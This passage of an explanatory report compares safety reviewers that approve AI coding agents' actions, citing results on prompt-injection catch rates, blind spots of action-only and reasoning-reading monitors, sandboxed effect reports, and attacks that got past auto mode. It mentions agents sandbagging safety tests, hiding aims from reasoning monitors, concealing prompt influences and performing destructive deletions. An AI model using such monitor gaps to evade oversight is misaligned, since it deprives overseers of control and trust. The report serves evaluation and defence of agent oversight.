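| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests and others not already allowed | Actions that would leave the sandbox |
| Real actions blocked | 0.4% of harmless tool calls | 0.9% of reviewed actions |
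| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks caught | 94.3% of synthetic attempts to leak data | 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections |

These figures can't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's overeager actions come from real sessions and OpenAI's are synthetic, and either set could be harder. OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate also doesn't measure correct approvals, because some of the denials were presumably right and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

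The choice of cases also affects the recall figures. OpenAI's 99.3% covers three types of attack. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. Auto-review scored 96.1% on a third test, MonitoringBench, which counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. By that rule, a reviewer with an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful action would catch 97% of runs that contain five of them.

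Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the agents themselves, since without a reviewer only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop.

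### Checking claims in a separate call

A tool's notes may be useful enough to keep but too unreliable to pass on unchecked, so Liu and Gao divided the work between two calls. The first compares each claim with the code and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The second audits the function using the remaining notes and a separate list of the refuted claims.

They chose this method on one set of functions, fixed their hypotheses, and then ran it once on 300 new pairs. These are the results for vulnerable functions with false assurances:

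| Model | Flaws caught with plain notes | Flaws caught after separate checking | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 54% | 66% | +5 to +19 points |
| Qwen Plus | 78% | 84% | −1 to +13 points |

DeepSeek Chat caught 23 flaws it had previously missed and missed six it had previously caught. Its accuracy with true notes stayed the same. Qwen Plus improved less, and both its improvement and its 5-point drop in detection with true notes could be due to chance.

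DeepSeek Chat's detection rose by 12 points, although false assurances had lowered it by only 6 points on these functions relative to true notes. The refuted assurances probably served as hints about where the flaws were, as in "The code does not check for a negative position." In the earlier comparison used to choose a method, listing the refuted claims raised detection by 13 points, while silently withholding them raised it by only 6. The lack of such hints would also explain why deleting all the assurances didn't help.

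The hint may be less useful outside the experiment. In the experiment, every false assurance concerned the check whose absence made the code vulnerable. A real analyser could also make a false claim about an operation that is safe for some other reason, and a prominent refutation might then cause a false alarm. The experiment couldn't measure this because patched functions never came with false assurances.

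### Facts that the system collects itself

The main drawback of hiding tool outputs is that the monitor can't trace where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, Anthropic's classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because hiding the outputs also protects the classifier from instructions planted in them.

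Missing information could matter most when a request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project that never reached the classifier. Overall, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

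Of the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It was about as likely to block a harmless action as a dangerous one, so its d′ was roughly zero. Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They also didn't test whether more information would have helped the classifier.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command calls. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and records what it changes, which files it reads and what connections it attempts. An approver sees a short report of these effects before the system keeps or reverses them.

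The test had 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same model acted as approver with different inputs:

| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
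| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More dialogue reduced harm but also made the approver block more of the safe twins, as a lower threshold would. Asking the model to predict a command's effects had the same drawback. Only the observed effects reduced both kinds of error, because they were the only input that reliably differed between a dangerous task and its twin.

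With those effects available, one dangerous task ended in harm when the approver didn't see the dialogue, compared with eight when it did. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it suggests that conversation can still mislead an approver that has good evidence. However, the test favours withholding the dialogue because no user in it wanted the file deleted. When a user does want a file deleted, the approver needs to know about the request.

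Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode with models from two other companies, one as the agent and one as the classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing the classifier with Caper inside Claude Code cut that to 6.9%.

Adding the report raised the approver's cost only slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019 per task. But Caper can't undo effects outside the container, and a malicious tool might detect the test and behave well until the real run. The report can also contain text that an attacker wrote.

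Anthropic made a more limited change of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode. It mainly gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the original attacks and a second set that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the change, so part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for flagging.

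### What the agent's reasoning would have added

An agent's actions don't always reveal its intent. An agent that deliberately does badly on a safety test may take no suspicious action, but the plan may appear in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. Neither auto mode's classifier nor Auto-review's reviewer reads that reasoning. Both companies describe monitoring this reasoning as a complement to approving actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its aims.

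OpenAI published a set of monitorability evaluations in December 2025 and has since compared monitors with and without reasoning in its reports on new models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish such comparisons, but that the companies are hard to compare because they use different tasks and measures.

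How much a monitor gains from access to a model's reasoning depends on what it is meant to detect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found monitors much weaker when they saw only actions. Many of its tasks ask whether a cue in the prompt influenced the answer, and in some examples the reasoning mentioned the cue but the answer did not. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to reasoning helped when an agent revealed a hidden task in its reasoning but left no trace of it in its tool calls.

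An agent's reasoning is less useful for finding influences that the agent doesn't mention. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven models prompts containing an irrelevant detail, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices before a choice of flights. The detail was only an aside in one version of the prompt, while the other version instructed the model to act on it and hide that it had.

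A monitor that knew which detail to look for caught 60% to 94% of the answers the detail had changed when the prompt asked for concealment, because the model tended to mention that instruction in its reasoning. When the prompt included the detail only as an aside, detection was 41 to 46 points lower on two of the four kinds of task and 11 points lower on a third. On the everyday choices, telling the model to concentrate on practical factors was meant to reduce bias, but the detail still changed its answers, and the main effect was to lower detection further, from 16% to 5%.

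Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, and better at controlling what it writes. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, monitors that see only actions work better on Astra than on the earlier model. OpenAI's production monitor for misaligned behaviour reads both reasoning and actions.

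A monitor that reads everything can be persuaded by the agent's reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. A company can limit that risk by using one monitor to read the reasoning for signs of intent and another to approve actions without seeing the reasoning. The agent's argument then can't sway the second monitor, provided that monitor's prompt doesn't include the first one's verdict.
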